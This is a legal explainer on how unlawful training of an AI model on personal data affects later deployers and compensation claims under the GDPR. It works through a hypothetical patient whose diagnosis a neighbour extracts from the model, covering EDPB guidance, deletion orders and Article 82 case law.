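How unlawful training affects later use of a model depends on what the model retains and who uses it. If personal data remains in the weights and the same company operates the model, an order to delete the data also prevents the company from using that data further. Without such an order, the authority decides case by case how far the unlawful training affects later use. A company relying on legitimate interest for its service has to count the earlier violation against itself in the balancing test. National law can be stricter. The Opinion cites an Italian provision that bars anyone from using data processed in violation of data protection rules.

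If a clinic takes over the model and the weights still contain Anna's data, the authority examines the developer and the clinic separately. The EDPB expects the clinic to check how the developer obtained the data, and this check should cover whether any of it came from a data breach. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to declare that their systems comply with data protection law. An authority may take this declaration into account, but it isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

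The clinic's balancing test can also include filters and access limits that the developer installed and the clinic can't circumvent. This helps a clinic that subscribes to a query service much more than one that downloads the weights. Many open-weight models come with little information about their training data, and a clinic that can't find out where the data came from would have trouble showing that it made an appropriate check.

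The duties may extend to people who don't think they are deploying anything. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) warns researchers that they may be responsible for the processing if a model they work with is personal data, and that fines can be imposed on individuals and universities as well as companies.

In the EDPB's view, the violation doesn't affect the clinic if the developer made the model anonymous after the unlawful training, but merely claiming that it is anonymous isn't enough. Once Anna's neighbour has extracted her illness from the model, that claim is very hard to defend, and a clinic that relied on it then has to check the model's origins. The clinic may learn of the extraction only if someone tells it. The EDPB notes that the developer's duty under Article 19 to notify recipients can apply here.

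A deletion order against the company that released a model doesn't bind everyone who holds a copy of it. An authority could make separate orders against other organisations in its jurisdiction, but it would have to find them first.

### Compensation

A person can complain to a supervisory authority, go to court, or do both. Under Article 82, anyone who suffers material or non-material damage from a violation of the GDPR can claim compensation. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that claimants must show actual damage as well as a violation, but that the damage need not be serious. Later that year, in a case about hackers who had stolen data from Bulgaria's tax authority, it held that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. The tax authority had to prove that its security was appropriate, but the theft alone didn't prove that it was inadequate.

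If an employer rejects Anna because of her illness, the damage is easy to describe, but she has to show that the model led to it. The employer could have learned of the illness elsewhere. If only her neighbour has seen the sentence, her distress may be enough for a claim, though probably not a large one.

It is less clear what Anna could claim if the company's own test found her sentence and nobody else had extracted it. KC and colleagues describe two views. On one, memorisation is already processing that needs a legal basis, so the violation occurs during development. On the other, memorisation is like keeping data in a system that nobody has yet broken into, and the company's duty is to reduce the risk. KC and colleagues think that memorisation needs a justification but that the harm grows as the information becomes accessible outside its original setting. Publication would then matter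 for a claim under Article 82 even before anyone is known to have found the sentence, because it gives Anna a better reason to be afraid.

When several controllers are involved in the same processing and are each responsible for the damage, Anna can claim the full amount from any of them, and that controller can then recover the others' shares. With a published model, this means she can sue the company that trained on her letter without tracking down every firm that used the weights. A controller escapes liability if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the damage. If the company tested its model properly and someone extracted her data with an unforeseeable technique, Anna may get nothing, even though her neighbour has read her diagnosis and the old weights are still circulating.
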